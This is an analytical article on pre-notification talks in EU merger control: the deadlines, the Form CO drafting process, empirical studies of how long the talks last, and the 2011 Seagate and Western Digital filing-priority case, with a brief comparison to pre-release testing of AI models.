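# Pre-notification talks in EU merger control, and whether AI release testing would repeat them

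## How the merger clock works and what happens before it starts

Under merger control, a public authority examines mergers and takeovers before they go ahead, and can forbid them or attach conditions if they would harm competition. For large deals in the European Union (EU), that authority is the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, which does this work through its Directorate-General for Competition (DG Competition). The main law is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), known as the EU Merger Regulation. It has applied since 1 May 2004, when it replaced a 1989 regulation.

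The Merger Regulation holds the Commission to tight deadlines, counted in working days, but they start only when the companies file a complete notification. By then, the companies and officials have usually been talking for some time, and in harder cases for many months. This earlier stage, called pre-notification, is voluntary and confidential and has no legal deadline, so it matters a lot how much of the real review happens then. A similar question applies to the government institutes that test AI models before release, since their contact with developers also tends to be informal and early.

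### Which deals, and the ban on closing early

The Merger Regulation covers "concentrations", which are deals that bring a lasting change in who controls a business. Two firms may merge, one may buy another, or several may found a joint venture that can operate independently. Whether the European Commission reviews a concentration depends on the companies' turnover, meaning their annual sales. The main test requires the companies to have a combined turnover of more than €5 billion worldwide, and at least two of them to have more than €250 million each in the EU. A lower set of thresholds covers deals with substantial sales in at least three member states. A deal meets neither test if every company involved makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state.

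Market shares don't affect whether companies have to file. Two giants in unrelated businesses must file just as two direct rivals must, so most filings are routine. In Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide, lawyers at Van Bael & Bellis report that just over 90% of the deals approved after a first-stage review in 2025 went through a simplified procedure, which uses a shorter form. In every case, the legal test is whether the merger would significantly impede effective competition, for instance by creating a dominant firm.

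The companies may not carry out the deal until the Commission clears it. This is the standstill obligation, and breaching it can bring fines of up to 10% of turnover. The Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for carrying out its takeover of PT Portugal before notifying the deal, and the Court of Justice reduced the fine by €9 million on appeal. The exceptions are narrow. A bidder in a public takeover may buy the shares if it notifies the deal without delay and generally does not vote them. The Commission can also lift the ban on request. According to Chambers, it does so only exceptionally, where the deal clearly poses no threat to competition and one of the companies, typically the target, would otherwise suffer serious harm such as bankruptcy.

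Companies have no deadline for filing, but the standstill obligation gives them a reason not to delay. A buyer that files three months later must also wait three months longer to complete the purchase.

### The deadlines after filing

The first review, Phase I, lasts 25 working days, or five weeks without holidays. It starts on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification. By the end, the Commission must find that the deal lies outside the Merger Regulation, clear it, or declare that it raises "serious doubts" and open an in-depth investigation. The period is extended to 35 working days if a member state asks to take over the case or if the companies offer a remedy, meaning a commitment (often to sell a business) that would remove the competition problem.

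The in-depth investigation, Phase II, lasts 90 working days from the day the Commission opens it. Remedies offered on or after day 55 extend it to 105. The companies can ask once, early on, for more time, and the Commission can add time later with their agreement, but these extensions may not total more than 20 working days. With every extension, the two phases last 160 working days, or 32 working weeks. Some cases take longer because the clock stops when a company fails to supply information and the Commission has to demand it by formal decision.

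Article 10(6) of the Merger Regulation gives these limits their force. If the Commission has not made a decision when time runs out, the merger counts as approved, which lawyers call deemed clearance. Missing most other official deadlines has little consequence for the authority.

An official who still does not understand how one of the markets works on day 24 of Phase I can recommend opening Phase II or let the deal through, but she cannot simply take another fortnight. Phase II is demanding for both sides. Chambers describes it as an exceedingly burdensome process of data requests and document production, and puts the share of notified deals that have ever reached it at 3%. The obvious way for an official to avoid this choice is to understand the market before day 1.

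### From the first email to the filing

DG Competition's *Best Practices on the conduct of EC merger control proceedings* is the official description of what happens before day 1. It is dated 20 January 2004, the day the Council adopted the Merger Regulation, and it replaced a 1999 version.

The companies first ask for a case team, the officials who will handle their merger. According to the European Commission's *Practical information* page, they should email the merger registry by noon on a Friday so that DG Competition can allocate staff the following week. A briefing paper goes with the request or follows it. DG Competition wants it to cover the background to the deal, the sectors and markets involved, the likely effect on competition in general terms, and the language of the case. In the 2004 scheme, this paper comes first because officials use it to choose the team. Today, according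 to Chambers, companies send a standard request form first, and the briefing paper often follows once the team is in place.

DG Competition suggests that companies make contact at least two weeks before the planned filing date, and earlier for complex deals. In simple cases, officials may just comment on the papers by phone or in writing. Otherwise they meet the companies, which should send their papers at least three working days before each meeting. DG Competition also prefers that the lawyers bring people from the business who know the markets.

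Most of the work goes into Form CO, the form companies use to notify a merger. The current version is an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023), which contains the detailed procedural rules. Companies must describe the deal and the reasons for it, report their turnover, and define the markets in which they operate. They must give the market definitions they favour and "all plausible alternative" ones, which can multiply the work several times over. A hypothetical market for industrial pumps, for example, might plausibly split by size, customer and country. Companies must also provide contact details for other firms in the market, so that the case team can question them later. The required internal documents include board minutes in which directors discussed the deal, studies written to assess it, and two years of analyses of any market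 where the deal could matter. Chambers reports that completed forms frequently exceed 100 pages and in complex cases can pass 1,000 before annexes.

The companies send a draft notification, the case team returns comments and questions, and the companies answer and redraft. DG Competition says that it normally needs five working days to review a substantially complete draft, and more if the papers are voluminous. Form COs outside the simplified procedure usually are voluminous, so five days looks more like a minimum than a typical figure. DG Competition sets no limit on the number of drafts or questions.

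DG Competition recommends that companies submit internal documents about the deal, such as board presentations, surveys and reports, as early as possible in the pre-notification talks. The case team may therefore read what managers wrote to each other about their rivals well before a formal investigation begins. DG Competition gives similar advice about efficiencies, the cost savings or other gains that a company wants to set against any harm to competition, because these claims take a long time to check.

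When the draft seems ready, the case team tells the companies. DG Competition says it is willing "in principle" to confirm informally that a draft is adequate, or to point out what is missing, but it keeps the right to declare the filing incomplete afterwards. The companies then file electronically, before 17:00 from Monday to Thursday or 16:00 on a Friday. A form that arrives later counts as received on the next working day.

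These times are not binding. DG Competition states in the same text that the document does not create or alter rights or obligations, and that a particular case may call for departing from it. A case team can keep a draft for three weeks, and a company can first call three days before it files, without breaking any rule.

The Best Practices text is more than twenty years old but still appears to be current. The International Competition Network's *ICN Merger Notification and Procedures Template* (2021), a standard description of each authority's procedure, lists the version of 20 January 2004 among the EU's current guidance. The European Commission refers companies to the Best Practices in the 2023 Form CO, adding that DG Competition updates them "from time to time", and still lists the title on its *Best practices* page. The draft guidelines that the Commission put out for consultation in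 April 2026 cover a different subject, how to judge whether a merger harms competition.

The rules and practice around the text have changed, however. The European Commission's *Merger Simplification Package* (2023) brought new procedural rules, a new notice on simple cases and revised forms. According to Chambers, companies can now expect a week or two of talks in simplified cases, while talks in complex cases can take many months. The two-week figure from 2004 is therefore still a fairly good guide for simplified cases, but almost no use to a company with a difficult merger.

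### Why nearly everyone talks first

The talks are legally optional. In the introduction to Form CO, the European Commission describes them as a voluntary "service". But Chambers reports that companies use them in nearly all cases, skipping them only for the very simplest deals.

The main cause is the rule on completeness. Under Article 5 of the implementing regulation, a notification takes effect on the day the Commission receives it, unless the information is incomplete "in any material respect". If it is, the Commission tells the companies in writing, in a declaration of incompleteness, and the notification takes effect only when the missing information arrives. Incorrect or misleading information counts as incomplete. If significant new facts come to light after filing, the Commission may move the effective date to the day it receives them. If it has already published the original filing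 date, it must also publish the later one, so the companies' customers and investors can see the delay.

The Commission decides whether a filing is complete, and even a small defect can count against it. Companies have to give personal email addresses for their contacts in other firms, and the Commission warns in the form that it may declare a filing incomplete if the contact details are inappropriate, such as general "info@" mailboxes. Companies must also cover every plausible market definition, and what counts as plausible is a matter of opinion, so a determined official could probably find something missing in any thousand-page filing. That power is little evidence of how officials behave, and DG Competition's own guidance points towards leniency in small matters. Officials may give companies a day or two to repair an omission before declaring the filing incomplete, unless the gap immediately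 hinders the investigation.

Still, a company planning its filing has to consider that the Commission can declare it incomplete. If the company files without talking to the case team first, the officials see a huge document for the first time when the clock already appears to be running, and the merger is deemed cleared if time runs out without a decision. They may be tempted to declare the filing incomplete, and sometimes that is correct. If the company talks to them first, it gets an informal signal that they will probably accept the form, so the voluntary talks make the start date more predictable.

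Companies also have their own reason to want extended talks, which Chambers notes may reduce the risk of going to Phase II. The timetable for remedies helps to explain why. A company that wants to settle its case in Phase I must submit its commitments within 20 working days of filing. Without earlier talks, it would have only those four weeks to learn what worries the Commission, decide which business to sell, and draft an offer good enough to remove the doubts. A company that heard about the worry two months before filing has much more time to prepare.

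The Commission also has an interest in starting work before filing. Phase I has a fixed length however complicated the deal, so according to Chambers, the Commission tends to move questions and analysis into the period before filing to avoid running out of time. This is the view of lawyers who represent merging companies, and they may notice the delay more than its benefits, but the incentive follows from the rules themselves. The companies bear most of the burden of waiting because of the standstill obligation.

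### The Commission's own reasons

DG Competition explains the talks on grounds of efficiency, arguing first that they prevent incomplete filings. In its experience, the notifications it had to declare incomplete usually followed very limited talks or none. This is believable, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because DG Competition gives no figures and companies that skip the talks may differ from the others in ways that matter, such as being rushed or badly advised. The argument is also slightly circular, because the officials who recommend the talks also decide what counts as complete.

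The strongest argument for pre-notification talks is that they can reveal problems early. Before filing, the companies and the Commission can settle whether the Commission has jurisdiction and which markets deserve attention. The case team can also work out possible "theories of harm", or explanations of how the merger would damage competition. DG Competition urges companies to disclose every market the deal could affect, even those where they see no problem, so that competitors don't raise unexpected objections late in the review. The Commission has good reason to want this, because it must decide within 25 working days and loses the case if it does not.

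Companies can also use the talks to request waivers. Form CO has to cover every kind of merger, so a fair amount of it will be irrelevant to any given one. The Commission can excuse companies from supplying information that its examination does not require or that they cannot reasonably obtain. Companies make these requests in the draft form, and DG Competition normally responds within five working days. The European Commission says the talks significantly reduce the required information "in the majority of cases". This benefits companies, although the Commission itself created the burden it is reducing. The Commission can still ask for the omitted information at any time during the formal review.

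### What the talks lack

The core of a merger investigation is sending questionnaires to customers, suppliers and competitors, which DG Competition says normally starts after notification. It allows earlier contact as an exception, if the deal is already public and the merging companies have had a chance to comment on the idea. For most of the talks, officials therefore rely on what the merging companies tell them and what they can find themselves. This limitation matters more the longer the talks last and the more they settle.

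Other authorities and the public are also less informed before a company files. Under rules set by the Council of the European Union, once a company has filed, the Commission must publish the fact that it was notified, with the names of the companies and the sectors involved, and must send copies of the notification to the national competition authorities within three working days. Before the filing, DG Competition promises the companies that it will hold the discussions "in strict confidence".

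The talks also do not end in a decision that anyone could challenge. The Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions under the Merger Regulation, but the decisions to clear a merger, investigate it in depth or prohibit it all require a notification first. A case team's remark that the draft needs another round of changes is not such a decision, and it leaves a court with little to review. Even officials' advice on jurisdiction creates no "legitimate expectations", so a company cannot hold the Commission to it later. A company can file over the case team's objections and oblige the Commission to put any finding of incompleteness in writing, but if the Commission makes that finding, the clock still does not run.

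Finally, most of the stage before filing has no deadline, including all the drafts of Form CO and all the questions about them. The Council of the European Union had considered deadlines for this stage, since it set them for referral requests. In these requests, companies ask before they notify for a case to move from the Commission to a national authority or the other way round. A member state has 15 working days to object. If the request is to send the case to a national authority, the Commission has 25 working days to decide, and the referral goes through automatically if it does not.

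## How long the talks last

The Commission publishes the date companies file a merger, but not the date they first asked for a case team or sent in a draft. Outsiders who measure the length of the talks therefore have to guess the start date, and they usually use the day the companies announced their deal.

Christopher Cook's *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation* (2017) applied this method to more than 1,100 first-stage reviews and 131 in-depth ones. Cook had an obvious interest in the result, because he was a partner in the Brussels office of Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that represents merging companies, and he wants the Commission to ask those companies for less. But he explains how he counted and gives enough figures for readers to check his conclusions, a couple of which need correcting.

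### From announcement to filing

Cook counted the days from the public announcement of a deal to the filing of the final Form CO. For Phase I, he used the decisions from 2000, 2005, 2010, 2014, 2015 and 2016, and had usable dates for 1,160 of 1,857. In-depth investigations are much rarer, so he went back to 1990 and had dates for 131 of 202. His method leaves out deals that the companies did not announce when they signed them, but he sees no reason for this to distort the long-term trend.

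Counting from the announcement date can overstate or understate the length of the talks. A company may announce a deal and wait months before it contacts DG Competition, perhaps because some other condition of the deal will take longer. Cook's method counts that idle time as talks. Other companies approach the Commission in confidence before they announce a deal, and his count misses those early talks. He thinks this is more common, which would make his averages too low. His data include deals filed on the day they were announced, although he regards filing without earlier contact as virtually impossible. To limit both errors, he left out cases where the gap between announcement and filing was five days or less, or more than 300 days.

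These are Cook's results for Phase I, in average days from announcement to filing:

| Year of decision | All cases | Normal procedure | Simplified procedure | Share of cases over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 54 | 53 | – | 11% |
| 2005 | 53 | 60 | 46 | 14% |
| 2010 | 71 | 81 | 58 | 24% |
| 2014 | 82 | 90 | 75 | 27% |
| 2015 | 69 | 90 | 58 | 21% |
| 2016 | 83 | 112 | 65 | 32% |

The average for all cases rose from 54 days to 83, but this understates the increase for a given kind of deal. The simplified procedure was new in 2000 and covered most filings by 2016, and these quicker cases pull down the overall average. For a normal case, the wait more than doubled, from 53 days to 112. The share of cases in the sample that took between 150 and 300 days to reach filing also rose, from 5% in 2000 to 14% by 2016.

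Cook's sample somewhat overrepresents bigger deals. His three averages for 2016 imply that about 38% of his cases that year followed the normal procedure. The European Commission's *Evaluation of procedural and jurisdictional aspects of EU merger control* (2021) gives a figure of about 30% for all 2016 filings. Correcting for this would lower the 2016 average from 83 days to about 79, so the main result would change little.

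Some simplified cases probably spent more than 100 days in talks before filing, given an average of 65 days, but Cook's comparison doesn't prove it. He infers it from the share of cases that took more than 100 days, which had overtaken the share that followed the normal procedure. However, the first figure is 32% of his sample, while the second is a percentage of all filings. Within the sample, normal cases outnumbered the long ones, so the long ones could all have been normal cases.

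For Phase II, Cook gives averages both to filing and to the final decision. Subtracting one from the other gives the time after filing, provided that both averages cover the same cases:

| Year of filing | Announcement to filing (days) | Filing to decision (days) | Announcement to decision (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1995 | 54 | 152 | 206 |
| 1996–2000 | 74 | 156 | 230 |
| 2001–2005 | 102 | 178 | 280 |
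| 2006–2010 | 104 | 186 | 290 |
| 2011–2016 | 127 | 210 | 337 |

Of the 131 extra days, 73 came before filing and 58 during the formal review. Cook attributes the longer formal review to new ways of extending the deadlines and stopping the clock.

### Working days and calendar days

Cook also claims that the average wait before filing in Phase I cases exceeds the Commission's legal review period "by a factor of more than three". The ratio is about 2.4, since the wait is 83 calendar days and the legal period is 25 working days, or 35 calendar days. Dividing 83 by 25 gives 3.3, but this mixes calendar days with working days. His claim holds for normal cases, where the wait of 112 days is 3.2 times the legal period, but not for simplified cases, where the ratio is 1.9.

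He makes a similar claim about Phase II, that the talks now "almost equal" the total time on the statutory clock, but his own tables don't support it. In 2011–2016 the wait before filing averaged 127 days and the time after it averaged 210, so the talks took about 60% as long as the formal review. He may again have confused working days with calendar days. Cook reports that Phase II reviews routinely take 125 working days or more, which is close to 127 in number but equals at least 175 calendar days. Even with no extensions, the two phases of a Phase II case would together need 115 working days, or 161 calendar days.

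He also estimates that the basic legal review periods make up between a quarter and a third of the time from announcement to decision. This holds at least for Phase I, where the average case in 2016 would be 35 days out of 118, or 30%. In Phase II, the formal review still took up most of the time.

### The Commission's own count

Cook wrote partly in answer to the Commission, which had widened the simplified procedure and trimmed its forms from January 2014. In March 2015, Margrethe Vestager, then the Commissioner for competition, announced that the talks had become shorter in both normal and simplified cases. In Cook's figures for 2015, the average did fall in simplified cases, from 75 days to 58, but it did not change in normal cases. Both averages rose in 2016.

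In the 2021 evaluation, the European Commission reports that talks in simplified cases took an average of 20 to 22 working days up to 2013, and about 18 to 19 in later years. Nineteen working days is less than four weeks, but Cook's average for simplified cases in 2016 was more than nine. The figures differ partly because the Commission starts counting when it receives the first draft of the form. By then, the companies have announced the deal, chosen their lawyers, collected their market data and written the draft. The samples also differ, because Cook covers only announced deals and drops those with very short gaps.

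Which starting point is better depends on what is being measured. If it is how quickly officials work, it would be unfair to count the weeks when a company was still writing its first draft, and Cook concedes that the first substantive submission might suit the Commission's purposes better. A company that wants to know when it can complete its purchase has to count those weeks too. Cook could think of no reason why the long-term trend should depend on this choice, but it could if the form required more information. Companies might then spend longer preparing the first draft, while the exchange of drafts took no longer than before. The Commission's figures would stay flat while the companies' wait grew.

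Another figure in the evaluation allows a rough estimate for normal cases. The Commission calculates that companies in simplified cases saved more than 25 working days in 2013–2019, including time saved in the talks. Simplified decisions usually come around working day 16, against day 25 for an ordinary Phase I clearance, so only nine of the saved days fall after filing. The other 16 or more must come from shorter talks. Talks in normal cases would then last at least 35 working days, or seven weeks, from the first draft. This assumes the Commission was comparing simplified cases with ordinary Phase I clearances, which is likely but not certain. Cook's average for normal cases in 2016 was 16 weeks from announcement.

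The Commission also counted the simplified cases that companies filed within five working days of the first draft, or with no draft. There were 23 in 2013, 48 in 2014, 23 in 2016, 44 in 2019 and 13 in 2020, out of 275 simplified filings that year. These figures only partly support the Commission's description of an increase from 2014 onwards.

Official figures on speed often leave out the talks. In the same evaluation, the Commission finds that merger proceedings as a whole have become shorter, averaging about 21 working days in 2019 compared with 24 in 2013. That count begins at notification, so the average would fall if a case team asked for two more months of drafts before notification and then issued its decision three days earlier.

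The European Court of Auditors' *The Commission’s EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020) has the same limitation. The auditors, who check the EU's spending and management, examined the files of 13 mergers notified between 2010 and 2017 and found that the Commission had met all the legal deadlines. This is unsurprising, because a merger is cleared automatically if the Commission misses a deadline, and the Commission has a good deal of influence over when the review period starts. The deadlines apply only after filing, so meeting them doesn't show how long the earlier talks lasted.

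### The slowest cases since 2023

The more recent figures come from another law firm, Dechert, which tracks what it calls significant merger investigations. For the EU in 2025, these were Phase I clearances with remedies and Phase II cases. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) lists only 11 of them, in a year with 384 filings. Its averages therefore describe a small minority of mergers, though that minority includes the ones in which the Commission found something to fix.

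Nine of the 11 were Phase I clearances with remedies. They took 11.9 months on average from announcement to decision, and only two took eight months or less. The legal limit for such a case is 35 working days, or about 1.6 months, which is roughly an eighth of that average. That leaves slightly more than ten months, close to Dechert's own average of ten months for pre-notification.

The other two were Phase II cases, and both ended in clearance without remedies. They averaged 15.5 months, with 8.4 before filing and 7.1 after. The formal review took about as long as in Cook's data (about 216 days against 210), but the time before filing was twice as long as his figure of a little over four months. Cook was wrong to say in 2017 that the talks lasted almost as long as the formal review, but in these two cases they lasted longer. Two cases are a very small sample, and a single merger can change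 an average considerably. In 2024, Korean Air's takeover of Asiana alone raised the Phase II average from 18.2 months to 22.5.

These figures also show that Cook's method would no longer work well for difficult mergers. He excluded gaps of more than 300 days as probable outliers, but the average gap for remedy cases in 2025 was ten months, or about 304 days.

Phase I remedy cases were much faster in the years that Cook studied, averaging 7.3 months in 2011–2016. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2023* gives an average of 12.5 months for the first nine months of 2023, and the 2024 average was 11.2 months. Some of this increase may reflect a change in the mix of cases. The number of significant investigations fell from an average of 23 a year in 2016–2020 to 13 a year in 2021–2025. If the easier problem cases have dropped out, the average duration would rise even if no kind of case had become slower.

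The newest figures are lower. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission cleared two mergers with remedies in Phase I between April and June 2026, and that both took about 7.8 months from announcement, close to the old average. Dechert puts the time from signing to filing at roughly five months, although subtracting the 35 working days of the Phase I review from its total leaves about six. Both deals had a narrow problem that the companies could solve by selling a single business or plant, and neither had to find a buyer for it before closing. Dechert does not treat these two deals as a new norm and still advises companies that expect a Phase I clearance with remedies to plan for 11 to 12 months.

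### What else the months contain

Dechert's ten months cover the whole period between the announcement and the filing. The Commission was not necessarily involved for all of that time, so the talks may have been shorter.

Preparation probably accounts for a large part of the difference between Cook's figures and the Commission's. In simplified cases, Cook's 65 days exceed the Commission's 18 to 19 working days by more than five weeks, and much of that time likely passed before a first draft existed. A company that has to write a thousand-page form will need longer. Some deals also begin with a request to move the case from national authorities to the Commission. Facebook and WhatsApp, for example, agreed their merger in February 2014 and made such a request in May. The referral procedure has its own deadlines, so a study that starts at announcement treats some time with deadlines as if it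 had none.

Companies may also delay filing because of other authorities. McDermott's *Q4 2025 EU and UK M&A news* describes a deal that the companies filed in Brussels ten months after announcing it, when they already had approvals from several other jurisdictions. McDermott, also a law firm, takes this as a sign that complicated deals need a lot of time in pre-notification. That may be right, but the announcement and filing dates alone can't show whether the companies needed that time, chose to deal with the other authorities first, or wanted all the decisions to arrive together.

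In remedy cases, the search for a buyer can also take time. The Commission sometimes insists on a "fix-it-first" remedy, where it must approve the buyer of the business being sold before it clears the merger. A company that expects this has a strong reason to start looking before it files. Under the more common "upfront buyer" condition, the Commission clears the merger, but the companies cannot complete it until they have an approved buyer. In Phase I cases from 2019 to 2025, that approval came an average of 5.3 months after clearance. Dechert's 11.9-month figure runs only to the Commission's decision, so it excludes this wait.

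Withdrawn filings explain little of the 2025 average. A company that runs out of time in Phase I can withdraw its notification and file again, which starts a new period of 25 working days. A researcher who looks only at the final filing would count the abandoned review as pre-notification. Dechert noted a return of this tactic in 2023 but found only one example in 2025. Even if the abandoned review in that case lasted seven weeks, it would add only about five days to an average of nine cases.

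All of these items make the talks look longer than they were. Confidential contact before the announcement makes them look shorter, and no outsider knows how much of it there was. The Commission could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the dates of the first request for a case team and the first draft once a merger is public. It must already have the draft dates for most cases, since it used them to calculate the averages in its evaluation.

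### Why the talks grew

Cook thinks the talks have grown longer because the Commission now wants far more information before it will accept a filing as complete. Competition lawyers call this front-loading, since questions and analysis move from the formal review into the time before it. Cook does not blame slow officials, because in his experience case teams have, if anything, become quicker at reading drafts and sending back questions. It is harder to explain why the Commission wants more information.

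One reason is that the EU's General Court overturned three of the Commission's merger prohibitions in 2002, in the cases Airtours, Schneider and Tetra Laval. Mario Monti, the competition commissioner at the time, accepted that the court was demanding a high level of proof and that the Commission would have to investigate more extensively. DG Competition appointed its first chief economist in 2003. Economic analysis of mergers became more common and more complicated, and companies had to supply the data for it.

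Those judgments made it riskier to block a merger on weak evidence. In 2006, the General Court made it riskier to clear one too, when it overturned the clearance in the Impala case after a third party appealed. Cook reads that judgment and the Court of Justice's 2008 ruling in the same dispute as requiring the Commission to prove the facts behind a clearance, just as it must for a prohibition. The decision has to explain why a market that looks harmless is harmless, so the case team asks about that market too.

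The deadlines hardly changed to allow for this work. The 2004 Merger Regulation allowed up to 35 extra working days in Phase II, but Phase I stayed at around five weeks. Major decisions can now exceed 500 pages, which Cook estimates is three to four times their length in about 2001. Case teams have to begin earlier because they must write several times as much in nearly the same period.

This explanation is convincing for difficult mergers, but, as Cook points out, it leaves a good deal unexplained. The Commission does not write a reasoned decision in a simplified case, so the courts' demands should matter little there. Yet the wait in simplified cases also grew, from 46 days in 2005 to 65 in 2016. The main judgments date from 2002 and 2006, and waits kept getting longer over the following decade, although the courts did not obviously tighten their demands.

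The timing in Cook's own tables also fits the theory poorly. In Phase II cases, the time before filing rose from 74 days to 102 around the defeats of 2002, as one would expect, but it barely changed in the period that includes Impala. It had also risen by 20 days during the 1990s, before any of these judgments. In normal Phase I cases, the wait grew by only seven days between 2000 and 2005. The largest increase, 31 days, came between 2010 and 2016. Organisations can take years to change their habits, so the effect may have been delayed, but a theory that allows for any length of delay is difficult to test.

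Heavier demands for information probably caused some of the lengthening on their own. Cook argues that the duty to cover every plausible market definition gives case teams wide latitude to ask for more. Companies that think a request unreasonable usually answer it anyway, because they want to stay on good terms with the officials and because appeals to a senior official or the hearing officer rarely succeed. Cook also accuses some case teams of keeping weak concerns alive as leverage, or of asking marginal questions to gain time. He offers no figures, and the accusation comes from lawyers who represent companies in these talks, but the rules do make such conduct possible.

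In the evaluation, the Commission rejects part of this criticism, maintaining that companies already had to cover all plausible definitions before 2014 and that the reforms of that year only clarified the duty. It also found that talks in simplified cases where the merging companies' businesses overlap were similar in length to those in simplified cases generally, so the difficulty of judging competition does not seem to be what makes simplified talks long. The Commission thinks questions of jurisdiction, such as whether a deal changes who controls a business, are often responsible. This evidence helps explain the simplified cases, but not why normal cases took 112 days.

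Workload may also lengthen the talks. The European Court of Auditors found that DG Competition's staff numbers had stayed fairly stable for ten years while merger filings and the volume of data to analyse rose. Filings rose from 277 in 2013 to 414 in 2018. If officials are short of time, they have to put filed cases before drafts because filed cases have legal deadlines. Cook's impression that case teams reply faster than they used to counts against this, but it is only an impression from 2017.

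Finally, companies sometimes choose long talks. Cook lists five complicated mergers, including Holcim/Lafarge, that spent 191 to 220 days in pre-notification and were then cleared in Phase I. He suspects that the companies used the talks in place of a Phase II investigation. He also argues that such cases are too rare to move the averages much, because only 69 of the 1,709 Phase I clearances in 2011–2016, or 4%, came with remedies. The arithmetic supports him for Phase I as a whole, since adding 100 days to each of those 69 cases would raise the average by only about four days.

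The effect would be larger for normal cases, because that group includes all the remedy cases. The same assumption would add about 12 days to the group's average, nearly a quarter of the 52-day increase between 2005 and 2016. The 4% may also be too low. Facebook/WhatsApp is one of Cook's five examples, but the Commission cleared it without any remedy, so it is not among the 69 remedy cases.

Since then, long talks followed by a short formal review seem to have become the usual route for mergers that need a remedy. *Back On Track*, a JD Supra article on merger remedies, describes the Commission as increasingly willing to settle even complex cases in Phase I if the companies have largely worked out the remedy before filing. In 2023 and 2024, about half of the Commission's clearances with remedies came in Phase I. In 2025 all nine did, and the companies in those cases spent longer before filing,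 on average, than the companies in the two Phase II cases.

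## The hard disk mergers of 2011: when the filing date decides the outcome

Long talks before filing usually delay a merger. They can also put it behind a rival's merger in the same industry, because the Commission has judged overlapping mergers in the order in which the companies formally filed them. In April 2011 Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, filed a takeover one day before its American rival Western Digital filed one. The Commission cleared Seagate's takeover without conditions, but cleared Western Digital's only after the company agreed to sell a factory.

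### Ahead until the last day

Western Digital was buying Hitachi's disk drive business, recently renamed Viviti, and Seagate was buying Samsung's. The dates below come from the European Commission's decisions on Western Digital, *Case No COMP/M.6203* (2011), and Seagate, *Case No COMP/M.6214* (2011).

| Step (all in 2011) | Western Digital/Viviti | Seagate/Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement signed | 7 March | 19 April |
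| Public announcement | 7 March | 19 April |
| First contact with the Commission | 10 March | 14 March |
| Formal filing | 20 April | 19 April |
| In-depth investigation opened | 30 May | 30 May |
| Final decision | 23 November, with conditions | 19 October, no conditions |

Western Digital was ahead of Seagate at every stage until the filing. It filed 44 days after announcing its deal, compared with an average of 127 days for Phase II cases from 2011 to 2016 in Cook's data. At the average pace, it would have filed in mid-July, almost three months after Seagate.

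Seagate spent 36 days in private talks with the Commission, then signed, announced and filed the deal on the same day. Cook's method would record those talks as lasting zero days. Western Digital filed the day after Seagate's announcement. The timing may be a coincidence, but it suggests that Western Digital's form was nearly ready and perhaps that the company hurried to file because of the announcement.

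### Counting the competitors

The Commission judges a merger by comparing competition after the deal with the competition there would be without it. The starting point is normally the market on the day of filing. Under the priority rule for overlapping mergers, officials judge the one filed first as if the other did not exist, and the later one as if the first had already happened.

Five companies made hard disk drives at the time: Seagate, Samsung, Western Digital, Viviti and Toshiba. Toshiba did not make 3.5-inch drives for desktop computers, so that market had only four. The order of filing therefore changed the number of competitors in each case:

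| Merger and place in the queue | All suppliers | Suppliers of 3.5-inch desktop drives |
|---|---|---|
| Seagate/Samsung, filed first | 5 to 4 | 4 to 3 |
| Western Digital/Viviti, filed second | 4 to 3 | 3 to 2 |
| Western Digital/Viviti, if it had filed first | 5 to 4 | 4 to 3 |
| Seagate/Samsung, if it had filed second | 4 to 3 | 3 to 2 |

The Commission had serious doubts about both mergers when it opened its in-depth investigations. In Seagate's case the evidence did not support them, and the Commission never issued a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional case against a merger. Western Digital received one on 18 August. The national competition authorities, which advise the Commission through a committee, agreed that Western Digital's merger would probably harm competition in three worldwide markets. The European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers*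 (2011) lists these as 3.5-inch drives for desktop computers, for consumer electronics and for one kind of business storage. In desktop and consumer drives, Western Digital would have had only Seagate left as a competitor. The committee saw no such harm in 2.5-inch drives, where Toshiba also competed.

Western Digital first offered remedies on 3 October. The Commission found them inadequate but accepted an improved offer at the end of the month. According to the press release reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *EU Approves WD Acquisition of Hitachi GST* (2011), Western Digital had to sell essential production assets for 3.5-inch drives, including a plant, and could not complete its purchase of Hitachi GST until the Commission had approved a buyer for the assets. Toshiba later applied to buy them.

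IT World Canada reported at the time that Western Digital would probably not have had to concede anything if it had filed one day earlier. Western Digital made a similar argument, noting that the Commission had raised no objections against Seagate. The table gives this argument some support, since if the filing order had been reversed, Western Digital's merger would have had the same competitor counts as the one the Commission cleared unconditionally.

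But the number of competitors is only part of the analysis, and the two targets were quite different businesses. Samsung bought major components such as read/write heads and had another company do much of its assembly, while Viviti made most of its key components itself. If that made Viviti the stronger competitor, losing it could have done more harm than losing Samsung, even with the same number of companies left. American officials, who were not bound by the order of filing in Brussels, also required Western Digital to sell Viviti's desktop drive assets to Toshiba, according to Australian Competition Law, a website that tracks merger decisions. The authorities may have influenced one another, so the American decision isn't independent proof. The priority rule clearly made Western Digital's case harder, but it may not be the only reason the company lost the factory.

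### The cost of another draft

Under the priority rule, a company that keeps redrafting until the case team is satisfied risks losing priority to a rival that files first. These filings were only a day apart, and one more round of comments can take a week.

Cook thinks the rule and the talks conflict. Companies in a concentrated industry plan their merger around the market as it stands when they announce it. If they fear that a rival will follow, they have a strong reason to file as fast as they can, even if that annoys the case team and increases the risk of a declaration of incompleteness. He asks the Commission to recognise this by not expecting endless discussions in such cases. Cook is not neutral, because his firm, Cleary Gottlieb, was Western Digital's lead antitrust counsel in Europe (*Western Digital Secures Antitrust Clearance in Europe*, 2011). But the conflict he describes does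 follow from the rules.

A company that files first can still end up second if its form is incomplete. If the Commission had found a material gap in Seagate's form on 19 April, and Seagate had needed two days to fill it, Western Digital would have gone first and Seagate would have been the company reducing desktop suppliers from three to two.

This gives case teams considerable influence over the order, because they comment on drafts and can find a filing incomplete. There is no sign that anyone used this influence to help Seagate, and the European Commission maintains that it treated both companies the same way. Western Digital complained that, before it filed, officials had asked for more information than Form CO strictly requires. In its reasoning on priority, the Commission answered this only indirectly, by stressing that the talks are voluntary and that both companies had chosen to take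 part. That is legally correct, but a company with a difficult merger can hardly treat the talks as optional.

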